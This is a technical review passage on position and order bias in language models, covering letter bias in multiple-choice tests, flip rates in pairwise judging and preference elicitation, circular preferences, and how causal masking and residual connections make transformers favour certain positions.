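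These results fit an older conjecture. *Order Matters*, Megagon Labs' summary of work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, attributes order sensitivity to a model's uncertainty among its top choices combined with a preference for certain positions. In the new results, uncertainty correlates with how many answers change, and the letter prior correlates with which letters they change to. Ok and colleagues did not intervene on uncertainty, so these correlations do not establish that it causes the changes.

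### Letters or slots

Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred certain letters or certain positions in the list of options. They first shuffled the option letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C, and RStd on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 5.1. They then removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, and RStd fell to 1.0. Both results suggest that the model preferred certain letters and that position mattered little.

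Among the other models, removing the letters left a substantial bias in LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, and slightly increased it in two Llama 2 models on some benchmarks. Removing the letters also changes how the model answers, so a fall in RStd does not measure the effect of the letters alone. With the open models, the researchers had to compare the probabilities of the full option texts, which usually lowered accuracy.

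A newer model showed nearly the opposite result. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took four-option questions from Ukraine's qualifying exam for judges and gave models the options with the question hidden. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time when the labels were Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. These similar rates suggest that it was not avoiding the letter A itself. The labels did affect how often it chose the last option, at 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% respectively. However, all three sets of labels ran in their normal sequence, so the test cannot distinguish an aversion to the first position from an aversion to whichever symbol begins a sequence. Shuffling the labels would separate the two.

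Worked examples in the prompt can add bias. *ABCD* (2026) uses questions made of random words, so that meaning cannot guide the choice, and finds that the choice depends on the labels, the position of the options and how the right answers are distributed among the examples. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved every right answer in MMLU to the same letter, repeated this for each letter, and recorded the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letters. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tested, the difference was 15.3 percentage points without examples and 56.9 points with five.

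### Answering strategies and the two measures

Hanna and Feng compared several ways of answering the same 1,140 questions from MMLU and 1,172 from ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions. With direct prompting, the model receives the lettered options and outputs a letter.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | MMLU RStd | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate | ARC RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
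| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.02 | 95.8% | 6.1% | 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.42 | 94.5% | 8.4% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.29 | 89.4% | 14.2% | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.56 | 77.2% | 30.0% | 2.26 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its choice on more than a fifth of MMLU questions when the options were reordered, but it was almost equally accurate wherever the right answer was placed. The changes favoured different letters on different questions and nearly cancelled out, so the model would seem unbiased if judged by RStd alone.

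Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason briefly before answering produced a similar pattern. Its RStd on MMLU fell from 5.56 to 0.81, while its flip rate barely changed, from 54.7% to 53.3%, which is within the margin of error. Dividing RStd by the flip rate isolates sd(H), which fell from about 0.10 to 0.015. Reasoning therefore made the model depend much less on which letter held the right answer, but left its answers almost as unstable as before. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points.

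Other models responded differently to the same instruction. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU rose by 7.3 points, and its flip rate fell by 7.2 points. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by one point, and its flip rate and RStd rose slightly.

In two-stage prompting, the model answers the question without seeing the options, then picks the option that matches its answer. This cut GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU from 20.3% to 12.6% with no significant change in accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, however, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 89.4% to 84.0% and raised its flip rate from 14.2% to 20.0%. The free answer stays the same in every rotation of the options, but their order can still affect the matching step, which presents them as a list.

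Hanna and Feng also replaced the matching step with a program that compares texts and ignores their order. This made the flip rate zero by construction, but accuracy on MMLU fell to 46.7% for GPT-4.1 mini and 37.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, because answers written without seeing the options often did not closely resemble any of them. When the model could see the options while writing its answer, accuracy with the same kind of program was 83.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, but the flips returned.

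Scoring each option from 0 to 100 in a separate prompt also removes the list. This raised accuracy on MMLU by about a point for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but lowered it by 6.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. The two smaller models mostly gave round numbers, and on roughly a quarter of the questions two or more options tied for the top score. Because a model sees only one option at a time, it has to express small differences between options on an absolute scale, which these two models often failed to do.

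All four models are small. Hanna and Feng accessed the models through commercial services that can return different answers to the same prompt even with sampling switched off. They repeated prompts for only 100 questions per benchmark, so some of the flips may be noise.

### Larger models and repeated prompts

Li and colleagues tested models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. When the models answered directly, without examples, the gap between the best and worst letter did not shrink steadily with size. It was 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 12.1 for the far larger Qwen3-235B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. With "Let's think step by step" added, the gap was 5.1 points or less for every model. In a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, the same instruction lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's RStd only from 5.5 to 4.5, so newer models seem to benefit more from it.

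The improvement did not carry over fully to other languages. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages.

Li and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length are nearly immune to position bias, but their measure shows only that accuracy changes little between placements. If accuracy differs by 4 points between two placements, the model must have changed its choice on at least 4% of the questions, but it may have changed on many more, because gains and losses cancel. Claude Haiku 4.5 would show little position bias on this measure, even though its flip rate is 22.5%.

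Ok and colleagues ran three closed OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions in four rotations, and asked the first rotation twice to control for noise. Each column of the table compares two calls, so the columns can be compared directly.

| Model | Answer changed when repeating one order | Answer changed when reordering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

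Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer measurably more often when the order changed. Its answers varied on 34.2% of the questions over all four rotations, but most of that variation would have occurred even if the order had stayed the same.

### Near-perfect scores and hidden questions

The strongest evidence that frontier models no longer have position bias comes from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from ten past tests, each with five options, in the original order and in one shuffled order. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the original order and 98.7% with the shuffled one, Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9% and 98.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.6% and 98.5%. No model's accuracy changed significantly, and none significantly favoured any letter.

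Two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored between 57% and 63%. The shuffle turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on 25% to 30% of the questions. Gains and losses were about equal. Ku takes this as a sign of random answering rather than position bias, but position bias would have the same effect, because a random shuffle moves about as many right answers into a favoured slot as out of it. Better evidence for Ku's reading is that the two models chose each letter about equally often, and that they gave the same answer to five repeats of an unchanged prompt on only 35% and 45% of the questions.

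The letter counts could not have revealed a bias in the frontier models. GPT-5 was wrong on about 1.2% of the questions, so even if every error had fallen on E, the share of E answers would have risen only from 20% to about 21%. Chance alone moves a 20% share by about 1.2 points in a sample of 1,037. The limit on the flip rate supports the same conclusion, since a model that answers five-option questions with 98.8% accuracy can flip on at most 6% of them.

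Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, makes this argument from a separate experiment. Tamba tested four models from different companies on questions from five MMLU subjects, with the answer options in every possible order, for a total of 24,000 calls. Position bias was detectable only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Frontier models score above that range on standard MMLU, so Tamba describes their bias there as unmeasurable rather than absent. The arithmetic supports the upper limit, but the lower one looks specific to Tamba's test, which looked for differences between subjects. Other studies found large biases in less accurate models. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, at 59% on MMLU, had the largest RStd in Hanna and Feng's comparison.

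Hiding the question prevents high accuracy from masking a model's preference for certain letters. Ovcharov first discarded the exam questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone, then showed other models only the options for the remaining 8,128. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose D 42% of the time and A 8% of the time, although A was the most common correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose B 59% of the time.

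On 400 of these questions, Ovcharov placed the right answer in each of the four slots in turn. Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the right answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. If a model ignored the options' content, its accuracy for each slot would equal how often it picked that slot, so the four accuracies would add up to 100%. Sonnet 4.6's accuracies add up to 143%, so it was using both the content and the slot.

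These results fit together if the slot matters only when the content does not settle the choice, as in the threshold model of pairwise judging. Suppose each of several options gets a bonus for its slot. The bonuses can change the choice only if the gap between two options' content scores is smaller than the gap between their bonuses. On the LSAT, the right answer is usually far enough ahead that the bonuses have no effect. When the question is hidden, the content scores are close, so the bonuses decide many choices. Jeong et al. (2025) rely on the same idea when they estimate a model's slot preferences from prompts with no content.

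The comparison is imperfect because Ku did not test Sonnet 4.6, and Ku's models reasoned at length while Sonnet 4.6 typically replied with a single letter. The pairwise tests by Norman and colleagues do offer some evidence from the same model. Sonnet 4.6 had two full answers to compare in those tests, and it rarely flipped on MT-Bench.

A high score also cannot be the only reason some frontier models look unbiased. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 was right on only 51.5% of the 8,128 questions, yet it still chose each letter between 22% and 27% of the time. Its accuracy varied by no more than 8.5 points with the position of the right answer. It appears to have little preference for any position, though by the pooling identity, choosing the letters evenly does not limit how often its answers change when the options are reordered.

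## Preferences and value judgements with no correct answer

Some questions have no correct answer, such as which of two good résumés is stronger or whether a state should threaten force in a crisis. If a model's answer to such a question changes with the order of the items, the change can't count as an error, and the model may have had no preference between them.

Measures built on accuracy, such as RStd, also cannot be used here. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the remaining checks, which amount to the flip rate and each slot's share of the choices over both orders. Neither measure shows why the order matters.

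### Three readings of a flip

The model may be indifferent between the items and choose by position because the prompt requires an answer. It may have a noisy preference, choosing X more often than Y but not always, so two runs can differ even when the order is the same. Or it may have a preference but follow a rule about position, such as taking the first item, that overrides it.

One trial in each order isn't enough to tell these apart, since all three can produce the same flip. Many trials in each order, with random sampling switched on, give more information. The table shows four hypothetical models.

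| Model | X wins when first | X wins when second | X's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Noisy preference for X | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always picks the first slot | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Preference for X and a pull towards the first slot | 90% | 20% | 55% |

In the first two rows, order has no effect, so any flips are sampling noise, and the overall share shows whether the model has a preference. The third row could come from either an indifferent model that picks the first slot by default or a model with a preference that its slot rule completely hides. In the fourth row, the slot decides most trials, but X still wins more than half of them overall.

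*Fragile Preferences* bases a test on this difference, comparing choices at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most likely reply, with choices at temperature 1, where replies vary. A preference for X is robust if the model picks X in both orders at temperature 0 and more than half the time at temperature 1. It is fragile if the model picks whichever option is in a particular position at temperature 0 but picks X more than half the time at temperature 1. If the model picks X half the time at both temperatures, the paper treats it as indifferent.

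A numerical example from the paper shows how randomness can uncover a preference. Suppose option a is worth 5, option b is worth 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. At temperature 0 the first option always wins, because 5.2 beats 5.1 and 5.3 beats 5. With a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 added to the first option's value, a wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and b wins 87.5% when it comes first. Over both orders, b wins 62.5% of trials.

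The test assumes that coming first helps both options equally. Testing both orders yields two percentages, which are only enough to estimate one preference and one advantage for coming first. If coming first helped option b more than option a, b could win more than half the trials even if the model had no preference between them.

### Résumés and paint colours

*Fragile Preferences* tested models on choosing the strongest of two or three résumés, or the best wall colour for a child's room. GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés, which covered four professions and four quality tiers. Each model proposed its own colours, also in four tiers, and the order tests compared only items from the same tier. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B each judged 768 résumé pairings at each temperature, and compared each colour pair 50 times in each order.

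All three models favoured the first slot when both items came from the top tier, and the second slot when both came from the bottom tier. With colours, Llama 3 8B favoured the first slot in the top three tiers, GPT-4o-mini in the top two and Claude 3 Haiku only in the top one. The researchers suggest that a model compares each item with an implicit standard, but they did not test this. The pattern rests on only one colour pair per model and tier, and one résumé pair per profession and tier.

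When choosing among three items, models sometimes favoured the one in the middle position. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always picked the middle colour in the second-lowest tier, and it favoured the middle résumé in three of the four tiers. Claude 3 Haiku picked the middle colour 83% of the time in the lowest tier. In one colour tier, however, Llama 3 8B never picked the middle colour and chose the first and last equally often.

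At temperature 0, the colour choices followed the slot at least 98% of the time in all 12 combinations of model and tier. The researchers had chosen pairs in which neither colour won consistently, so this figure does not show how common such pairs are. At temperature 1, one colour won significantly more often in eight of the 12 combinations, so the flips at temperature 0 concealed a preference in those eight. The other four may be true ties or preferences too weak to detect, since even a 60–40 split in 100 trials falls just short of significance.

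The researchers also attached men's and women's names to the résumés. When a pair had one man and one woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time, but it chose the candidate in its favoured slot 92.8% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku chose its favoured slot in 84.3% of these pairs, and Llama 3 8B in 72.3%. Llama's figure was 89.2% when both candidates had the same gender, so gender sometimes outweighed the slot, nearly always in the woman's favour. Individual names also mattered, with Claude 3 Haiku choosing "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 trials.

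Order therefore had a larger effect than gender, at least on closely matched résumés. But if an employer shuffles the applicants, the order effect falls evenly on men and women, while a gender bias still favours the same group.

### Counting a flip as indifference

Some researchers summarise a model's choices with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked in both orders, usually ten times per prompt, and pooled the answers. They then treated the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

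P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the pooled data, a model that always answers "A" looks indifferent, like the shopping agent that always takes the first card.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model is indifferent between two options when it picks the same position in both orders. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, picking whichever option was listed first. In both orders, it preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. Across many models, utilities fitted to pooled data from both orders also predicted unseen choices markedly better than utilities fitted to a single order.

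Neither result rules out a slot bias that hides a weak preference. Under the threshold model of pairwise judging, GPT-4o would give the same six answers if it slightly preferred the car to $3,000 but its bias toward the first option was stronger than that preference. Pooling would improve the fit whether or not GPT-4o had this preference, because the utility model has no term for the slot. Sampling at temperature 1, as Mazeika and colleagues did, recovers some of these weak preferences, but not when the model answers "A" on every run.

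Pooling can also make a preference look weaker than it is. In the last row of the table above, X's odds of winning are 9 to 1 when it comes first and 1 to 4 when it comes second, which gives a pooled share of 55%. If position multiplies or divides the odds by a fixed factor, the odds without that effect are √(9 × 1/4) = 1.5 to 1, so X would win 60% of the time.

Another objection is to forcing the model to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, revisited the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. They compared 11 countries in both directions on two rating scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair when that option was available.

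The ranking in the forced version is unlikely to be an order effect, because a rule based only on slot would have cancelled out over the two directions. The content must have influenced the ratings, but this doesn't establish that GPT-4o values some lives more, since it stated no such preference when it had a neutral option. The neutral answers don't prove indifference either, because developers may have trained the model to say that all lives are equal. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates between lives, so the studies did not measure quite the same thing.

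A no-preference option does not reliably identify ties. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) gave this option to three models that return a choice with probabilities instead of writing text. On 187 pairs of jokes for which most human raters had voted "neither", Perplexity Decider chose the option 88 times, Jev 43 times and Clef Flash 19 times. On 53 pairs of replies that human raters had scored as equal overall, none of the models chose it.

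When asked which of two replies was more helpful, Clef Flash showed almost no average bias towards either position. But when asked which was less helpful, it chose the same reply on 67.7% of pairs. A lack of position bias is therefore weak evidence that a choice expresses a preference.

A utility function that predicts choices well may not predict other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 fitted rankings predicted more than 85% of unseen choices. The models then produced work for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the work won. The paper reports a gap between the fitted utilities and how the models behaved.

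### Order checks in studies of values and decisions

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, had eight models recommend actions in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. They ran every prompt five times at temperature 1 and shuffled the options on each run. All five runs agreed on 43% of the prompts about escalation, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear action in others.

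Shuffling the actions keeps their position from biasing the overall rates. However, disagreement between runs then reflects both random sampling and order effects. Repeating some prompts in a fixed order would have separated the two.

Jensen and colleagues checked how often each slot was chosen. In the escalation scenarios, each of the five slots received between 16.5% and 22.7% of the choices. These shares are close to even but, by the pooling identity, they put no upper limit on the flip rate. In the arms-control scenarios, which had two options, Llama 4 Maverick chose the second one 65.3% of the time. If the shuffling was balanced, it would choose the second slot in both orders, and so flip, in at least 2 × 0.653 − 1, or about 31%, of cases. That is a large flip rate for a choice about whether to cooperate on arms control, although Jensen and colleagues conclude that position is not a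 major concern.

The GYROval benchmark has a more serious problem, because its scores mix a model's preference for a value with any preference for the second option. It gave 20 models scenarios with two legitimate courses of action, and scored each model by how often it chose the one expressing a particular value, such as autonomy over obedience. The main run presented the options in one fixed order. Of the 141 items that an automated check could classify, 129 put the option expressing the scored value second.

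Suppose two models have no preference among these values, but on a fifth of the items one model chooses whichever option comes second and the other chooses whichever comes first. On the remaining items, both choose the counted value half the time. Their scores on the 141 items would be about 58% and 42%, and order alone would account for the 17-point difference.

Didenko and colleagues ran a pilot with both orders and found no substantial effect, but they did not keep records of the pilot's size, models or results. The main run repeated each item at least 30 times at temperature 0, which can't reveal a slot bias. Their main finding, that the models' ranking stays similar across topics, roles, languages and temperatures, can't reveal one either, because a slot bias that stayed the same in all these conditions would make the ranking look more stable. The researchers acknowledge the risk and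 plan to repeat part of the study in both orders.

In *CCD-Bench* (2025), seventeen models chose among ten responses to each of 2,182 dilemmas, with each response representing a cultural region. The benchmark rotated the options so that position bias would not favour any region. The paper describes the remaining position bias as negligible and attributes this to the rotation. But rotation spreads the bias evenly over the regions without making the models less biased. When models chose the Confucian Asia response, it was in the first slot 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

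*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's deployment setting shifts its preferences far more than option order, paraphrasing or temperature does. The shifts occurred mainly in subjective decisions, such as trade-offs between harms, while answers to questions with an objective basis stayed stable.

### Why a scale can survive flips

Many studies combine thousands of comparisons into a scale, so they don't need each verdict to be right. They often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score and calculates the odds that one item beats another from the difference between their scores.

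*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeats published political science research using Jev, one of the models Agrawal and Mamidi tested. In one study, Jev compared pairs drawn from 1,402 survey answers about interest rates and chose the more knowledgeable answer in each pair. In another, it judged which of two answers expressed more uncertainty about a breach of the US debt ceiling. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the second, while repeating an identical prompt changed it only 1.4% of the time. Yet the scales built from the original and reversed orders correlated at 0.982.

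A rough calculation shows why reversing the order of every pair barely changes the ranking. The first study had 28,040 pairs, so each answer appeared in about 40. At a flip rate of 8.8%, reversing every pair changes about 3.5 of an answer's 40 results. If the answer came first in about half its pairs, a bias toward one slot turns some losses into wins and some wins into losses, and the net change is typically about two wins, or 5 percentage points. This is small compared with the range of win rates, which run from near zero to near 100%. If win rates are spread evenly over that range and the flips are independent, the expected correlation is about 0.99.

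The flips also came mostly from close pairs, so most of them swapped answers that belonged near each other on the scale. Jev could declare a tie, so its winning option sometimes had a probability below 50%. These cases made up a fifth of the pairs in the first study but 84% of the flips. None of the 12,103 pairs with a winning probability above 95% flipped.

This protection depends on mixing the slots, as it does on a leaderboard, and GYROval's main run did not mix them. Even a good scale doesn't make individual verdicts reliable. A researcher comparing groups of respondents can tolerate a flip rate of 8.8%, but a job applicant who loses a single comparison because of the order gets no benefit from the average.

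### Stable under every swap, and still circular

A coherent set of preferences must also be transitive, so a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The swap test can't establish transitivity because it checks one pair at a time.

Suppose a judge compares two answers at a time on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks the one that wins on at least two of the three. From best to worst, the answers rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity and C, A, B on brevity. A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The rule ignores the order in which the answers are presented, so swapping them never changes the judge's choice, but its preferences are cyclic and no utility function can represent them.

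Transitive choices don't guarantee order consistency either. If an experimenter always lists items alphabetically, a judge that always picks the first slot will produce a perfectly transitive ranking, in alphabetical order. Jev's results are a milder example. Among 80 survey answers compared in every pairing, only 0.8% of the 82,160 possible triples were circular, even though the model's choice flipped with the order on nearly 9% of pairs. Mazeika and colleagues also found circular preferences in under 1% of triples for the largest models, but only after pooling both orders, so that figure doesn't measure how often the models flipped.

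Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether circular preferences remain after order effects are averaged out. Two LLM judges compared different models' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval. The researchers ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on which answer comes first. They then looked for circular preferences among three models' answers to the same instruction.

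With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of instructions produced a circle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) when the three models differed clearly in strength, and 8.5% did when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were between 20.9% and 22.9%, regardless of how much the models differed in strength. Deciding each of the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a circle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's averaged preferences were only slightly more coherent than random choices.

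A simple count exaggerates some of these failures, because a 49% preference in the wrong direction counts the same as one of 0%. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how far each probability was from the one implied by the other two comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B should equal the log-odds that A beats C minus the log-odds that B beats C. GPT-3.5-Turbo's deviations were again about twice as large as GPT-4-Turbo's. The researchers conclude that position bias contributes to circular preferences but is not their only cause.

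A mixture of rankings could also cause cycles. If a model uses each of the three rankings in the example above on a third of its runs, every run is coherent, but across runs A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two-thirds of the time each. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers some support for this. The study controlled for order, wording and labels, and found that several underlying rankings predicted models' choices better than a single ranking did.

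As with flips, averaging hides much of the problem. When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, the win rates among 20 models contained no circles. But leaderboards often compare every model with a single baseline, and the choice of baseline could still change the ranking. GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4-Turbo when the baseline was Llama 3 70B, and below it when the baseline was Claude 3 Opus.

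## How a transformer comes to depend on order

Order changes verdicts in grading, multiple-choice tests and questions of preference, so the cause is probably something the models have in common. Most of them are decoder-only transformers, in which a causal mask stops each token from attending to the tokens after it. The mask alone can make a network sensitive to order, but it doesn't determine which position a model favours. Much of that preference comes from training.

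### Where the symmetry breaks

Attention without a mask or a positional encoding is equivariant. Suppose π moves the token in slot i to slot π(i). The raw score between two tokens depends only on their vectors, so it moves with them:

z′(π(i), π(j)) = z(i, j),

where the prime marks the rearranged prompt. The sum that turns scores into weights has the same terms in a different order, so the weights move with the tokens too. The token now in slot π(i) gets the same weighted average, Σⱼ w(i, j) v(j), that it got in slot i. The steps between attention layers process each token separately, so the whole stack is equivariant.

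The causal mask limits the sum at slot i to slots 1 through i, whichever tokens fill them. When a token moves from slot 2 to slot 1, its sum loses the term for the token that used to come before it, so its vector changes.

Without a positional encoding, a transformer needs at least two masked layers for token order to affect the verdict. In the first layer, the last token, which produces the verdict, attends to the original token vectors, and their weighted average is the same in any order. In the second layer, it attends to vectors that the first layer has mixed in a way that depends on the order.

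### Why the first token gains with depth

Take three tokens, and suppose that each one spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, so that token i gives each of them a weight of 1/i. The attention matrix is then

first token: (1, 0, 0)
second token: (1/2, 1/2, 0)
last token: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

After one layer, the last token draws equally on all three. In the second layer it again takes a third from each vector, but those vectors are now mixtures. The first token's vector still comes entirely from the first token, while the second token's vector is half from the first and the last token's is a third from the first. The first token's share in the last vector is therefore

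1/3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11/18.

The second token's share is 5/18 and the last token's is 2/18. These shares don't depend on the tokens' content. The first token gains because every later token passes on some of the first token's information.

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the first token's share in every later token's vector also tends to 1 as the number of layers grows when attention is unequal. Their proof applies to a network made only of attention layers. It assumes that the weights behind the raw scores, and the accumulated product of the matrices that transform the vectors, stay bounded however many layers there are.

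The proof relies on attention weights never being exactly zero. With bounded weights, each token gives at least a fixed amount ε to every token it is allowed to read. In each layer, at least a fraction (j − 1)ε of the total share held by token j and everything after it passes to earlier tokens, and the mask prevents any of it from coming back. The total is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − (j − 1)ε per layer. In the three-token case, ε is 1/3, so the last token's share falls from 1/3 to 1/9 to 1/27 over successive layers.

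Positional encodings can work against this drift. Wu and colleagues also analysed an encoding that lowers the raw score by m for each token of distance, which favours nearby tokens. After t layers, the most influential token is about t/(eᵐ − 1) places back. With m = 0.5, that is about 18 places after 12 layers and 37 after 24, so adding layers still moves influence towards the start. RoPE had a similar but much weaker effect in a simplified version of their model.

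### What residual connections restore

Deep language models don't collapse onto their first token, although the proof by Wu and colleagues predicts that they should. Wu and colleagues left this mismatch as an open problem. Their proof omits the residual connection, which adds each layer's input back to its output, so that a token keeps part of its old vector. The table shows how much each of the three tokens contributes to the last vector, first with attention alone and then with an equal mix of attention and the old vector.

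| Layers | Attention alone: first, second, last | With residual: first, second, last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |
| 4 | 89%, 10%, 1% | 56%, 24%, 20% |

With residual connections, the middle token has the smallest share after two and three layers, so the shares form a U-shape. By the fourth layer, the last token's share is smaller than the middle token's, and with this constant mix the first token's share would eventually approach 100%.

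Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived a formula for the same uniform model with a very long prompt. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, H the number of layers and α the weight on attention, with 1 − α on the old vector. The influence on the last token is spread over the prompt with density

ρ(x) = (1 − α)ᴴ δ(1 − x) + Σᵣ C(H, r) αʳ (1 − α)ᴴ⁻ʳ (ln 1/x)ʳ⁻¹ / (r − 1)!,

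where r runs from 1 to H and C(H, r) is the number of ways to choose r layers out of H.

The formula adds up all the routes by which information can reach the last token. The first term covers the route that uses the residual connection in every layer. This route starts at the last token, so δ places its weight, (1 − α)ᴴ, at x = 1. The other terms cover routes that pass through attention in exactly r layers. The binomial factor is the total weight of those routes. The logarithmic factor describes where they start, and it is flat for r = 1 but rises steeply towards the beginning of the prompt for larger r.

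With two layers and α = 1/2, the density is ½ + ¼ ln(1/x), plus a spike of weight ¼ at the end. The density is about 1.65 at 1% of the way through the prompt, 0.67 halfway through and 0.5 just before the end, so its lowest point is next to the last token rather than in the middle. The spike favours only the last token of the prompt. When the prompt contains a list, the last item is usually several tokens long and often has an instruction after it, so the favoured token may not belong to any item.

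Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, obtained a broader U-shape. They let the weight on attention, λₜ, vary from layer to layer and estimated it from the sizes of the vectors in trained models. In their model, the causal mask moves influence towards the start, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards the end. They also proved that, at unlimited depth, all influence collapses onto the first token if the sum of the λₜ is infinite, as with a constant ½, but each token keeps some influence on its own vector if the sum is finite, as with λₜ = 1/t².

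They then compared their predictions with the measured influence of each token in 30 combinations of model and text collection. On average, the measured influence would have to move 9% of the prompt's length to match the predictions, compared with 62% for the attention-only theory and 60% with λₜ fixed at ½.

Chowdhury objected to an earlier version of this work because measuring weights in trained models can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of training. Chowdhury therefore measured influence in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights and found a strong peak at each end of a 2,048-token prompt. Removing RoPE barely changed the influence profile (rank correlation 0.99), because random vectors have no preferred direction and rotating them therefore doesn't change their scores on average. Untrained GPT-2 networks, which use an absolute encoding, had profiles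 of the same shape.

The U-shape remained after training. In the pretrained Qwen2 network, the highest influence was about 1,000 times the lowest, compared with about 100 times before training, and the peak at the end had spread over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens. A peak that wide could cover the last item in a list.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each position contributed to predicting the next word at each layer of four trained models. The last positions became more important in deeper layers and the first ones less so, even when the words were in random order. Despite the apparent contradiction, this is compatible with the idea that the first token gains influence in deeper layers, because the study measured the contribution of the vectors held at each position inside the network. By the final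 layer, only the last vector can affect the prediction, but it may still hold a great deal of information from the first token.

### Options that cannot read the passage

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested whether the mask affects answers, which influence profiles don't show. They moved the passage in reading-comprehension questions and left the four options in order. Across 21 decoder-only models of up to 9 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage before the question and options, and 54.5% with the passage at the end.

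A simple explanation is that, when the passage comes last, the mask prevents the network from using it to compute the vectors for the options. Only the final tokens of the prompt can then combine information from both.

Ok and Lee considered two other explanations for the gap. Unfamiliarity with the passage-last order is unlikely to be the main cause. If it were, instruction-tuned models should show a larger gap, because their training data contains many prompts with the passage first. Their gap was 14.1 points, against 14.7 for the matching base models, and five worked examples with the passage last raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. However, both kinds of model could have learned the usual order in pretraining. The models also showed little sign of forgetting the options while reading the passage, since they could repeat them correctly 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5%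 with it first.

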